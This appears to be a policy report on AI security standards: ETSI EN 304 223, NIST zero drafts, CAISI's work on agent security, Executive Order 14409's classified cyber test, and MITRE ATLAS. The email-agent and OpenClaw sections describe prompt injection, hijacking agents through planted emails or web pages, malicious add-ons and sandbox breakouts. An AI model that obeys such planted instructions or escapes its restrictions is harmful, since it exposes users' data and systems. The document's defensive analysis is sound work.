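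Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and it wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and so much of the expertise. It also cited a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. However, an independent may be a consultant with clients in the industry, and the number of experts from each group doesn't show who writes the text.

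The Commission's main argument is against barring anyone with an interest, which is a stricter proposal than disclosure. A bar would exclude most participants, perhaps including van der Veer, but publishing a list of interests would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said mainly that it did not hold the information, that it had to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that the effect on their business model would need to be assessed.

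The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports the outcome. In her decision of 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration and judged that the Commission properly reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures. The Commission may soon have an opportunity to do so, since it has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one that governs European standards. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe.

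OWASP could do part of this on its own by keeping a public record of each passage it submits to a committee, with the date and its authors' names and employers. The Exchange's own text is free of copyright, so OWASP could publish its submissions without revealing a confidential draft. Readers of the finished standards could then see which advice came from the Exchange and look for evidence from other sources.

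## How a British code of practice became a European standard

On 8 December 2025 ETSI adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as a European Standard. Its text is nearly identical to a voluntary code that the British government had published ten months earlier. CEN and CENELEC took more than ten months just to move prEN 18282 from a working draft to its enquiry.

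### Five texts in two years

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published their *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023, together with foreign partners. The guidelines advise developers on designing, building, deploying and running AI systems. For example, they suggest considering a simpler model, because people can interpret it more easily. Agencies from 18 countries put their names to them, according to DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, in which the department turned the advice into a draft code. The later steps followed quickly:

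| Date | Step | Who approved the text | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Joint guidelines | NCSC, CISA and partner agencies | – |
| 15 May 2024 | Draft code, open for comment until 9 August | DSIT | About 180 |
| 31 January 2025 | Final code | UK government | 261 |
| 15 April 2025 | Technical Specification TS 104 223 | ETSI members on its AI security committee | 74 |
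| 8 September 2025 | Draft standard goes to enquiry and vote | The same committee | 146 |
| 8 December 2025 | European Standard EN 304 223 | National standards bodies | 91 |

ETSI published the standard later in December but announced it in January 2026, which is the date some accounts give.

ETSI took a little longer to produce the specification than the 74 days that separate it from the code. DSIT had planned to submit the code in September 2024. The web page for the final version of DSIT's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) already gave the specification's number, so the committee had presumably started work by then. The whole process, counted from the guidelines, took about 25 months. That is the fairer figure to compare with the four years of ISO/IEC 27090, whose committee had to write its own text, and it is still only about half as long.

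### Why ETSI could move quickly

DSIT gave ETSI a text that already looked like a standard. The text used "shall" and "should" as standards bodies do, and after the call for views DSIT added a scope and a glossary to match the usual structure. ETSI also had a committee ready to receive it. *Polish presidency AI workshop* (Cadzow, 2025) dates the committee's first meeting to December 2023 and counts 16 publications by May 2025. Scott Cadzow chairs the committee and co-wrote ENISA's 2023 report on AI standards with two others.

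DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) gives three reasons for choosing ETSI: industry has a large role there, its standards are free, and its process is usually fast. Some respondents had wanted DSIT to work through other standards bodies.

ETSI's members, who include companies and government departments, can approve a technical specification through the committee that wrote it, without a national vote. The committee can then propose the same text as a European Standard, which requires a national vote. Hall explains in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that national bodies such as BSI gather comments in their own countries and cast the votes. ETSI combines the public enquiry and the vote in a single ballot, whereas CEN normally holds two.

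The main advantage of this order is that companies get a usable document early. The specification had been public for almost five months when the ballot opened, so anyone who had tried to follow it could report what didn't work. But five months is a short trial, and a company that had just started to apply the specification would have had little to report.

The earlier endorsement must have helped too, because a national body can hardly call a text misguided when its own country's cyber agency signed the guidelines it is based on. But the agencies' support for the standard was indirect, since they had signed advice that DSIT only later turned into requirements.

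Two less flattering reasons probably mattered as much: the European Commission had not requested the standard, so its officials had no reason to delay it with a review, and the text is very general. It is much easier for companies and governments to agree that developers should test their systems than to agree on which tests they should run.

### What the call for views found

DSIT received 123 responses. Of the 116 respondents who answered its main question, 80% supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard, 11% opposed the plan and 9% didn't know. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

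That is a good result, but the percentages give a trade association and a private individual equal weight. techUK (2024), which represents British technology companies, reported that most members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted binding requirements immediately.

Respondents were much less satisfied with the level of detail. 45% thought the draft was detailed enough to improve security, 32% did not, and 23% were unsure. Even among those who said yes, the most common comment was that the code needed more detail or guidance. DSIT nevertheless called the 45% "a majority" and cited this support when it decided against adding sub-provisions. It commissioned a separate implementation guide, which is a sensible way to help small companies, but the requirements remain as general as before.

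The call for views produced little evidence on cost. Of the 65 organisations that answered, 62% expected the requirements to affect their finances or their work in other ways, but very few gave figures. DSIT said it believed that good security cost less than a successful attack. This may well be right for many companies, but the responses did not provide the data to show it.

### What changed from version to version

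Almost all the substantive changes came from the British consultation:

| Subject | Draft code, 2024 | Final code, January 2025 | Specification, April 2025 | Standard, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing staff training on AI security | Required at least every six months | Required "regularly" | Same | Same |
| Being able to restore a system to a known good state | Required | Recommended | Same | Same |
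| Publishing hashes of model components | Recommended | Required | Same | Same |
| Designing systems to withstand attacks | No such provision | Required | Same | Same |
| Disposing of data and models | No such principle | New principle | Same | Same |
| Outside documents cited | Pointers for readers | Pointers for readers | 21 listed as necessary | The same 21 listed as optional |

After the consultation, DSIT made some duties stricter and others looser. Training is the clearest example of a duty that became looser. An assessor could have checked compliance with a six-month limit, but DSIT removed every fixed period to avoid being too prescriptive. The code's accompanying guide defines "regularly" as anything from continuously or daily to once a year, depending on the risk.

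DSIT also cut four draft provisions on testing to two, after some respondents called them too detailed and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red-teaming. The lack of measurement standards therefore directly weakened the code, which is a documentary standard. Laboratories still have no common test.

ETSI changed much less. It replaced "UK consumers" with "consumers", added notes on how the roles relate to those in the EU AI Act, and included maintenance among an operator's responsibilities. The testing provisions are worded identically in DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), ETSI's (2025) specification, and the standard.

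The change to the references affects what a company must do to comply. ETSI's specification described 21 outside documents as necessary for applying the text, including a white paper from Amazon and a quick guide from Google. Read literally, this required a company to consult its competitors' marketing material. The September draft, which the Slovenian standards body SIST reproduces in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), already lists the documents as optional, so the committee had corrected this before the vote.

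The OWASP AI Exchange is one of the 21, and the standard cites it under ten of the 13 principles, more often than any other source. OWASP's influence is easier to see here than in ISO/IEC 27090, although a citation doesn't show which words, if any, came from the Exchange.

#### Mistakes that survived the vote

The quick procedure also seems to have left a gap in the definitions. After the call for views, DSIT added a group called "affected entities", defined as people and technologies that are "not directly affected by AI systems". A job applicant rejected by a CV-ranking model is directly affected but doesn't use the model, so the applicant seems to be neither an affected entity nor an end-user. The standard recommends that companies support both groups after a security incident. Read literally, this leaves out the applicant, who has the most to lose.

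Some cross-references look wrong as well. The provision on protecting training data refers readers to the supply chain clause for how to secure it, but the relevant requirement, for separate development environments, is in the infrastructure clause. Another cross-reference points to the infrastructure clause for provisions on open source, but that clause has none.

Both faulty cross-references were in the April specification, and the odd definition was in the code of practice. All three small mistakes passed through ETSI's committee and a three-month national ballot. A later edition can fix them, but they suggest that few voters read the text closely, or that the combined ballot discouraged corrections. ETSI adopted the standard on the day voting closed, which left little time for a technical revision.

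### Thirteen principles and 72 provisions

The standard groups 13 principles into five phases of a system's life. Each principle has between two and nine provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The standard is voluntary, but a company that claims to follow it has to meet every requirement that applies to it.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With a "shall" |
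|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Training staff, designing for security, assessing threats, keeping humans responsible | 26 | 18 |
| Development | Protecting assets, infrastructure and supply chain, keeping records, testing | 31 | 22 |
| Deployment | Informing and supporting users | 5 | 4 |
| Maintenance | Updating, monitoring | 8 | 3 |
| End of life | Disposing of data and models | 2 | 2 |

ETSI (2025) called the 72 provisions "trackable", and most of them name who is responsible. A *developer* creates or adapts a model or system, a *system operator* deploys it in an organisation, and a *data custodian* controls the data it relies on. One company can hold several of these roles. This division is among the most useful parts of the text, because a company that buys a model and connects it to its own files can easily assume that the supplier has dealt with security, while the supplier assumes that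 the company has.

The requirements are strongest where ordinary software security is already well developed. All six supply chain provisions contain a "shall". Only three of the ten provisions on testing and monitoring do, compared with 74% of the 62 provisions outside testing and monitoring. A company can therefore meet most of the requirements by keeping inventories, records and plans, while much of the work of checking whether its defences hold remains optional.

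### Testing an email agent

Suppose a software company sells an agent that reads and answers email, and a law firm installs it. The software company is the developer and the firm is the operator. ETSI doesn't list the evidence they need, but an assessor could reasonably ask for the following:

| Provision on testing | Force | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has tested the agent as part of a security assessment | Shall | A dated report naming the version, the attacks and the results |
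| The operator tests it before deployment, with the developer's support | Shall | The firm's own results, from before the agent went live |
| Both use independent testers with relevant skills | Should | The testers' contract and their experience with language models |
| The developer shares its findings with the operator | Should | The copy that the firm received |
| The developer checks whether outputs reveal private parts of the model or its training data | Should | Results of attempts to extract them |
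| The developer checks whether outputs give operators or users unintended influence over the system | Should | Results of tests in which users try to override the agent's instructions |

The operator's duty to test is valuable because the law firm may have given the agent access to a client database that the developer never saw. The supply chain provisions also require companies to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. After a major update, however, new security tests are only recommended.

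The provision in the last row of the table doesn't quite cover indirect prompt injection, because a stranger who hijacks the agent by email is neither its operator nor its user. ETSI's introduction lists this attack among the risks that set AI apart from other software, but the provisions never mention it. An assessor could therefore accept a report that leaves it out, although a careful one would include it under the general duty to manage threats.

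### Requirements without thresholds

The standard can be criticised for not setting a level of security. The developer must have tested the agent, but doesn't have to achieve any particular result. CAISI's experiments showed that testing with old attacks can badly understate the danger, yet a developer who ran only those would meet the testing requirement. As worded, the requirement would also allow a developer to run new attacks, see most of them succeed and release the agent anyway.

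An assessor could object under the provision that systems must "withstand adversarial AI attacks". But people hijacked every model in Gray Swan's competition at least once. If withstanding attacks means resisting all of them, probably no agent complies, and if it means resisting some, nearly every agent does. ETSI also tells companies to accept that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even with controls, and lets operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing those controls. Two law firms could therefore protect the same agent very differently and both comply.

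The criticism is fair for testing but not for the standard as a whole, since many security measures don't need a threshold. Developers must publish a hash for each model component they supply to others, and an assessor can check the hash in minutes by downloading the file and computing it again. The same goes for a public policy on reporting vulnerabilities, or a log of where and when a developer collected its training data.

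The provision on permissions is probably the most important one for the email agent. It is a "shall" provision, so the developer and the operator must give an AI system only the access to other systems that it needs for its function. An assessor can compare the agent's tools with its job and ask why an agent that only sorts mail can delete files.

DSIT and ETSI were right to leave out numbers. A maximum attack success rate would need a fixed set of attacks, which would be out of date within months, whereas European Standards last for years.

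Even without an agreed pass mark, the standard could have required developers to record and report which attacks they tried, how many attempts they made at each task, who carried out the attacks and how often they succeeded. Buyers could then have compared a developer that tried 31 old attacks once with one that paid a red team for a month, whereas the current text allows both to write "tested".

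### The implementation guide and conformity assessment

DSIT commissioned the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* from John Sotiropoulos of the software company Kainos, who is also a core contributor to OWASP's work on language models. The guide gives examples for four kinds of organisation: one that builds a chatbot on someone else's model, one that trains a fraud detector, a large model provider, and a small developer that releases its model openly. It refers readers to OWASP's top ten lists, among other sources. The examples aren't binding, because companies may meet the code's provisions in other ways. ETSI planned to issue its own version of the guide as a technical report, TR 104 128.

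Sotiropoulos deliberately left out how to verify that a company complies, since standards bodies write separate documents for that. ETSI's document is TS 104 216, which the standard refers readers to for guidance on evaluating systems. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, TS 104 216 was still in development in January 2026, so ETSI adopted the requirements before finishing the method for checking them. Until assessors share a method, two of them may issue certificates based on quite different amounts of testing.

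ETSI (2026) did release a more general specification that month, TS 104 008, on continuously assessing AI systems that change through updates and retraining. ETSI considers occasional audits insufficient for such systems. The email agent is one of them, since its supplier might replace the underlying model several times a year. But the specification covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security, and more frequent checks don't make up for a vague requirement.

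ETSI also announced TR 104 159, a report on applying the standard to generative AI, with more prescriptive text where necessary. ETSI listed deepfakes, false information, confidentiality and copyright as the report's topics. It did not list hijacked agents, although confidentiality might cover some of the harm they do.

### The AI Act and adoption so far

EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but following it does not by itself give a company the presumption that it complies with the AI Act. Only a standard that the Commission has cited for that purpose does so, and the Commission assigned the writing of those standards to CEN and CENELEC. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under the directives or regulations that the ETSI standard supports. ETSI cites the Act only as background, mainly to explain which of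 the standard's roles correspond to the Act's providers and deployers.

The standard's content would also make citation difficult. The Act protects people's health, safety and rights, while ETSI lets an operator choose controls according to its "corporate risk tolerance". The Commission could object to this meaning of "risk", as it did with ISO/IEC 42001. A company that follows EN 304 223 will still have records and test reports to help show how it meets the Act, but it has to make that case itself.

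Because EN 304 223 is a European standard, the national standards bodies that belong to ETSI had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its own a week later. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026) repeats ETSI's claim that the standard applies globally. Anyone may use it, but only those national bodies have to adopt it.

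It is unknown how many companies follow the code. DSIT proposed in 2024 to monitor its uptake but does not appear to have published any results. It did find that a significant number of British security firms offer services that match parts of the code, so companies can buy help, but this does not show that many do. DSIT also promised to update the code to match ETSI's text but had not done so by May 2026. The delay probably does little harm, because the two texts differ so little.

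The AI code could still become legally binding in Britain. Britain published a voluntary code for internet-connected consumer devices in 2018, and later based mandatory security requirements on it in the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. Some respondents wanted DSIT to do the same for AI immediately, but DSIT declined and gave priority to the ETSI standard. If Parliament did make the code binding, the missing thresholds would matter much more, because a court would have to decide what it means to withstand an attack.

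## Three faster procedures in the United States

ETSI moved quickly because the British government gave it a nearly finished text. NIST hopes to do the same for other standards bodies with "zero drafts", preliminary standards it writes before a committee starts work. Two other American projects avoid the formal standards process altogether. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, now updates its public catalogue of attacks on AI every month.

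### NIST's zero drafts

NIST launched the pilot in March 2025, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation, Accelerate Standards Development* (2025). ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, is the US member of ISO.

People had told NIST that they needed AI standards soon, and that the committees needed a wider range of expertise. These aims conflict, because a committee with more members has more disagreements to settle. NIST therefore consults widely before the committee begins:

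1. It proposes topics and asks which ones matter most and what each standard should cover.
2. For each topic it chooses, it publishes an outline and collects comments.
3. It writes a draft standard and revises it after further rounds of comment.
4. It submits the text to a standards body along with a proposal for a new project.
5. If the body accepts the project, its members change the text as they see fit and vote on it.

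The committee's experts can then skip much of the working-draft stage, when they would normally write the text themselves, but all the votes still take place.

NIST offered four topics for drafts and chose two. One draft covers public documentation of AI models and datasets, and the other covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST set aside the remaining topics, which were terms for the parts of AI systems and technical measures, such as watermarks, against the risks of synthetic content.

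None of the four is about security, although NIST's March 2026 slides still ranked security and privacy among the topics that were urgent and ready for standardisation. NIST was most likely trying to avoid overlap with existing projects. ISO/IEC 27090 was already well advanced when the pilot began, and the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI includes two parts on red-teaming.

NIST intends the draft on testing as a general framework and has said it will not focus on specific methods, so it will not fill the gap in tests of hijacking. A company could use the framework to decide what to test and how to record the results, but would still have to find its own attacks and decide how many times to try them. NIST (2025) asked for comments on an outline by 12 September 2025, and its project page still had only an outline at the end of July 2026.

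NIST has also released guidance on designing evaluations, separate from the pilot's two zero drafts. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests. NIST took comments on the guidance until 6 October.

#### How much time a zero draft could save

The documentation draft came out in July 2026, 16 months after the launch. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026), it contains templates for describing datasets and models. Comments closed on 16 September, and NIST said the next version might be the final one. NIST does not appear to have submitted either draft to a standards body yet, or named the body it has in mind.

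If NIST sent the documentation draft to ISO/IEC in January 2027, the default voting and comment periods would take 38 weeks in total. The standard would then appear more than two and a half years after the pilot's launch, even if the committee needed no time for meetings or answering comments. On the quickest path, which skips the committee draft and the final ballot, the two remaining votes would take 24 weeks.

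That would still be faster than the four years of ISO/IEC 27090, but most of the work would have moved from the committee to NIST. In Europe, prEN 18282 took 15 months to get from a ready draft to its enquiry, which is also discouraging. A zero draft will save a lot of time only if the early consultation settles arguments that would otherwise come up in the committee, and no committee has tested this yet.

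The drawback is that one country's agency makes the early choices. NIST picks the topic, sets the scope and decides which comments to accept, and no foreign standards body has a vote until the text reaches the committee. Members can rewrite it then, but people given a detailed draft usually amend it rather than start again. NIST acknowledges that the drafts "ultimately will be NIST proposals", whatever the public contributed.

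The process is more open than a working group in that every submission goes on the public record, and NIST may credit significant contributions. An outsider could compare a company's comments with the final wording, which nobody can do for OWASP's contribution to ISO/IEC 27090.

#### Why NIST hands the drafts over

NIST could publish the documents as its own guidance, as it does with most of its work on AI. It gives them to standards bodies instead because US policy favours an "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary" approach to international standards, in which government agencies are one group of participants among many. Since 1996, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act has also required agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies, where practical, instead of writing their own.

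Companies know the products, pay for many of the experts and have to apply the result, so a standard they helped to write is more likely to be workable. The United States also has commercial and diplomatic reasons to work through standards bodies. NIST's strategy links standards to American trade and leadership, and under the administration's AI Action Plan, the State and Commerce departments are to use standards bodies to promote American values and "counter authoritarian influence". Other countries are more likely to accept a standard from a body where they vote than a document from a US agency.

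Leaving the lead to industry can delay security tests, because a company whose agents are easy to hijack has little reason to speed up a test that would reveal it. By writing a first draft, or zero draft, NIST can give a committee a subject that no company wanted to pay to develop. It has not yet used zero drafts this way.

### Asking about agent security

NIST started at an earlier stage on AI agent security, by asking the public what it should do. CAISI published a request for information in the Federal Register (2026) on 8 January 2026 and accepted responses until 9 March. It asked people who build or use agents for concrete examples, case studies and recommendations, which it might use in its tests, measurement methods and guidelines.

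CAISI received more than 500 responses, which suggests great interest, but many probably contained little that a drafter could use. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review for the Technology Policy Institute, puts the number of substantive comments filed in March at just over 80.

NIST published its own summary in May, about two months after the deadline. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back their adoption. Respondents also thought the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementing security measures, help organisations share information, and promote standards.

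This is useful as a list of what people want, and NIST produced it quickly. But agreeing that old principles need adapting is much easier than agreeing on how to adapt them. Respondents didn't have to accept a common text or answer one another's objections, so their agreement is much weaker than the consensus that ISO and IEC require.

The request became part of the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which CAISI announced on 17 February 2026. The initiative also includes a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act, with comments due by 2 April. If an agent logs in with its owner's password, the company can't tell from its records whether the person or the agent sent an email, and blocking the agent means blocking the person too. Giving the agent its own identity would solve both problems, but it wouldn't stop anyone from hijacking the agent.

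CAISI planned to start holding listening sessions in April on what prevents particular industries from adopting AI. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) listed the industries as finance, health care and education.

Ten months after the announcement, the initiative's main published result on security is the summary of responses. The initiative does not appear to have produced a standard, and NIST's control overlay for agents, which should draw on the responses, is late. The November 2026 draft of NIST's catalogue of attacks deals with agents at length, but NIST was working on that catalogue long before the initiative began.

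A request for information gathers knowledge before drafting begins, while the experts in an ISO working group pool theirs later. It also reaches far more people, including those who could never spend years on a committee. But it adds a stage to the process, so it saves time only if the drafts that follow need fewer corrections.

### Executive Order 14409: a classified test in 60 days

The order concerns what AI models can do to other computer systems. Anthropic had announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and the administration wanted to know about such abilities before developers released their models.

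The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) puts three bodies in charge of the test and the arrangements around it: the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects classified systems. They must consult several others, including NIST. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting a shorter list of officials that does not include NIST's director. NIST therefore advises on how to set up the test but has no stated part in deciding what the results mean.

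For a developer, the procedure should go roughly like this:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is likely to be covered.
2. Officials assess the model's cyber abilities with the classified benchmarks, and the director of the NSA decides whether it crosses the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
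4. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

#### What is voluntary

All of this is voluntary for developers, and the order expressly creates no licence or permit requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme would have gaps if major developers did not take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if 30 days were too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money for the work.

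Some critics doubt that developers have much choice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also spoke of de facto licensing.

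Both events show what the government can do to a developer it disagrees with. A company that remembers them will find it hard to refuse a request for access, regardless of the order's provisions on permits. The events are not evidence of how the framework works, because they took place before it was finished and export controls are a separate legal power.

#### Was the deadline met?

The 60 days ended on Saturday, 1 August 2026. On Monday, 3 August, a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official didn't reveal the framework's contents. The statement didn't cover the classified benchmarks, and it is not publicly known whether they were also ready.

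Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It excludes models with openly published weights. During the government's review of up to 30 days, the framework calls for storing the model in a high-security environment, limiting which employees can use it and keeping detailed logs of everyone who does.

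Axios' *Scoop* (2026) later reported, on 9 September, that companies had commented on a draft but could not copy or photograph the final version, so they were relying largely on memory. That version had no procedure for publicly reporting real incidents that advanced models cause before release. Smaller developers may know even less, and Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

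The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. It was still unpublished a month later, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including whether developers may share models with foreign governments. A non-profit watchdog has sued the administration for information about the reviews, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

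#### Ability to attack and resistance to attack

The NSA's test measures how well a model can attack other systems, whereas CAISI's hijacking tests measure how well an agent resists attack. Even a perfect version of the NSA's test would therefore leave open the main question of AI security, which is whether a model can resist attack. A model could score low on the test because it is poor at hacking, and still forward a user's inbox to an attacker who plants an instruction in an email.

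The two measurements are related because an attacker who hijacks an agent can use all of its abilities. The same weakness is therefore more dangerous in a model that is good at hacking. A security team would want to know both how easily someone could take control of the agent and how much damage it could then do, but the order provides only for the second measurement.

The conditions for handling models during the review are closer to AI security in the usual sense, since secure storage and access logs protect a model from theft. These conditions matter because collecting unreleased models makes a government a more attractive target, a risk the Congressional Research Service also raises.

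Leaving out open models makes some sense for an arrangement about early access, because no government can take back weights that people have already downloaded. But it means the arrangement doesn't cover models whose safeguards anyone can remove. CAISI has tested such models separately, including GLM-5.2, but it used its own methods, so nobody outside the government can compare its results with the NSA's.

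#### A score that outsiders can't check

The order skips the public proposal, open comment period, ballot and publication, which are all the stages of the ordinary process that involve outsiders. This is largely why the agencies could work to a 60-day deadline. ISO/IEC allow longer than that for the enquiry vote alone.

Keeping some of the test secret makes sense, because developers can't train a model on tasks they have never seen, and a realistic test of hacking skill may contain security flaws that nobody has fixed. But the threshold is classified along with the tasks, and officials share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

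If the NSA finds that a model crosses the threshold but the developer's own tests put it well below, the developer can't rerun the NSA's classified test to find out why. The three government institutes that compared their scores in 2024 could trace the differences because they exchanged code and transcripts. The NSA could easily make mistakes in its setup, and far fewer people could notice them in a classified test.

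Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* also asks who gets to see the results of such evaluations. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, including one that MITRE runs, as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and their staff already work with classified material. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

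This is a sensible compromise, although the centres depend on government money. The agencies could also publish a definition of what the test measures while keeping the tasks secret, and have a second cleared laboratory repeat the test on the same model. The public would still have to trust the result, but at least two groups would have had to agree on it.

The secrecy may extend to other government tests. In June, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on the most advanced models. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, so any such instructions didn't cover everything. But GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model that anyone can download. Losing the findings on American models with private weights would matter more, because outsiders have no other way to examine those models as closely.

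### MITRE ATLAS: publish first, correct later

MITRE's ATLAS is a fully public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, organised by what the attacker is trying to do. A *tactic* is the aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and a *technique* is a way of achieving it. MITRE links techniques to mitigations and to case studies of attacks that criminals or researchers have carried out.

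MITRE used to update ATLAS irregularly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists three updates in 2024, with a seven-month gap between March and October, and five in the first ten months of 2025. Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) reports that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. It attributes the change to a project that began in 2024 with 16 other organisations, including Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike, several banks and a hospital group. That mix is better than a group made up mostly of security vendors, because banks and hospitals bear the consequences of the advice.

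The same project helped produce the first rapid report, on an AI agent called OpenClaw. MITRE (2026) describes OpenClaw as an open-source assistant that clears its user's inbox, sends emails, manages the calendar and checks them in for flights. To do this, it needs access to much of what its user has, and it works without constant supervision.

#### The OpenClaw report

Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, announced the report on 9 February 2026. It covers four cases, so the time to publication depends on which one starts the clock:

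| Date of the case | What researchers found or demonstrated | Days to the report |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the internet, along with login details for other services | 15 |
| 26 January | A malicious add-on could run an attacker's code on the user's computer | 14 |
| 1 February | Opening a malicious link could give an attacker control of the computer | 8 |
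| 3 February | A web page could give an attacker lasting control of the agent | 6 |

Six to 15 days is fast by the standards of any formal body. An ISO/IEC committee needs at least eight weeks just to approve starting a project.

MITRE (2026) identified seven new techniques. A table in the report matches 14 techniques, old and new, with ten mitigations, but doesn't show which mitigations were new to ATLAS. Most of the mitigations limit what the agent can do. These include narrower permissions for the agent and its tools, human approval for risky actions, restrictions on using tools after the agent has read untrusted material, and separation of the parts that read from the parts that act. Others protect the agent's memory, keep logs, or filter the model's inputs and outputs.

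An OpenClaw user could have applied several of these the same day, for instance by removing the agent's permission to delete files. NIST and OWASP also recommend limiting permissions.

MITRE listed the mitigation for three of the 14 techniques as "Still Under Investigation". The three are getting someone to open a malicious link, changing the agent's own settings, and breaking out of the agent's restricted environment. They make up most of the attack of 1 February, so the report contained little guidance for one of its four cases. That case involved a flaw in particular versions of OpenClaw, and a corrected version is normally a better remedy for such a flaw than general advice. MITRE was right to publish the gaps, since readers could at least see which techniques had no recommended mitigation.

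#### What MITRE skips

MITRE publishes without holding a ballot or waiting for public comment. It then asks readers for corrections and new cases, which it can include in the next monthly release. Publishing first suits a catalogue of attacks, because a warning is almost useless two years late and a mistake does limited harm if MITRE corrects it soon.

The loss is greater for the mitigations. MITRE lists filters against six of the 14 techniques, including prompt injection, although NIST's catalogue warns that attackers can fool such filters. The report gives no test results for any of the ten mitigations, and there was hardly time to run tests in six days. The entries look the same as they would if the mitigations had been tested, so a busy reader may take them for proven remedies.

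MITRE's evidence also doesn't fully support its claim to have found the most likely techniques. MITRE counted which techniques appeared most often in the four cases, and treated an attack's maturity as a measure of how likely it is in practice. But the cases came from researchers, who choose attacks that are new or interesting. Four demonstrations can show that an attack is possible, but they are a very small and unusual sample of what criminals do.

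Monthly changes also cause trouble for auditors. A company that agrees in a contract to cover every technique in ATLAS takes on duties that may grow every few weeks. To avoid this, the contract would have to name a dated release, and it would slowly go out of date like any other standard. ATLAS works better as a source of warnings and test ideas than as a list of requirements.

The project is also adding attacks faster than mitigations. Cunningham and Dotter count more than 45 new techniques and variants, and more than ten new mitigations. The gap somewhat overstates the problem, because one good restriction on an agent's tools can stop many techniques. But an attack needs to succeed only once to be demonstrated, whereas showing that a defence works takes many attempts to break it, and a monthly timetable leaves little time for that testing.

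The project has begun to build tools for such tests. It wrote software that recreates attacks, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot, and lets the user choose the model. In May 2026 MITRE was still planning to release the code. With it, a bank could run the same attack on its chatbot before and after adding a filter to see whether the filter made a difference.

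## MOSAIC and the attempt to align competing guidance

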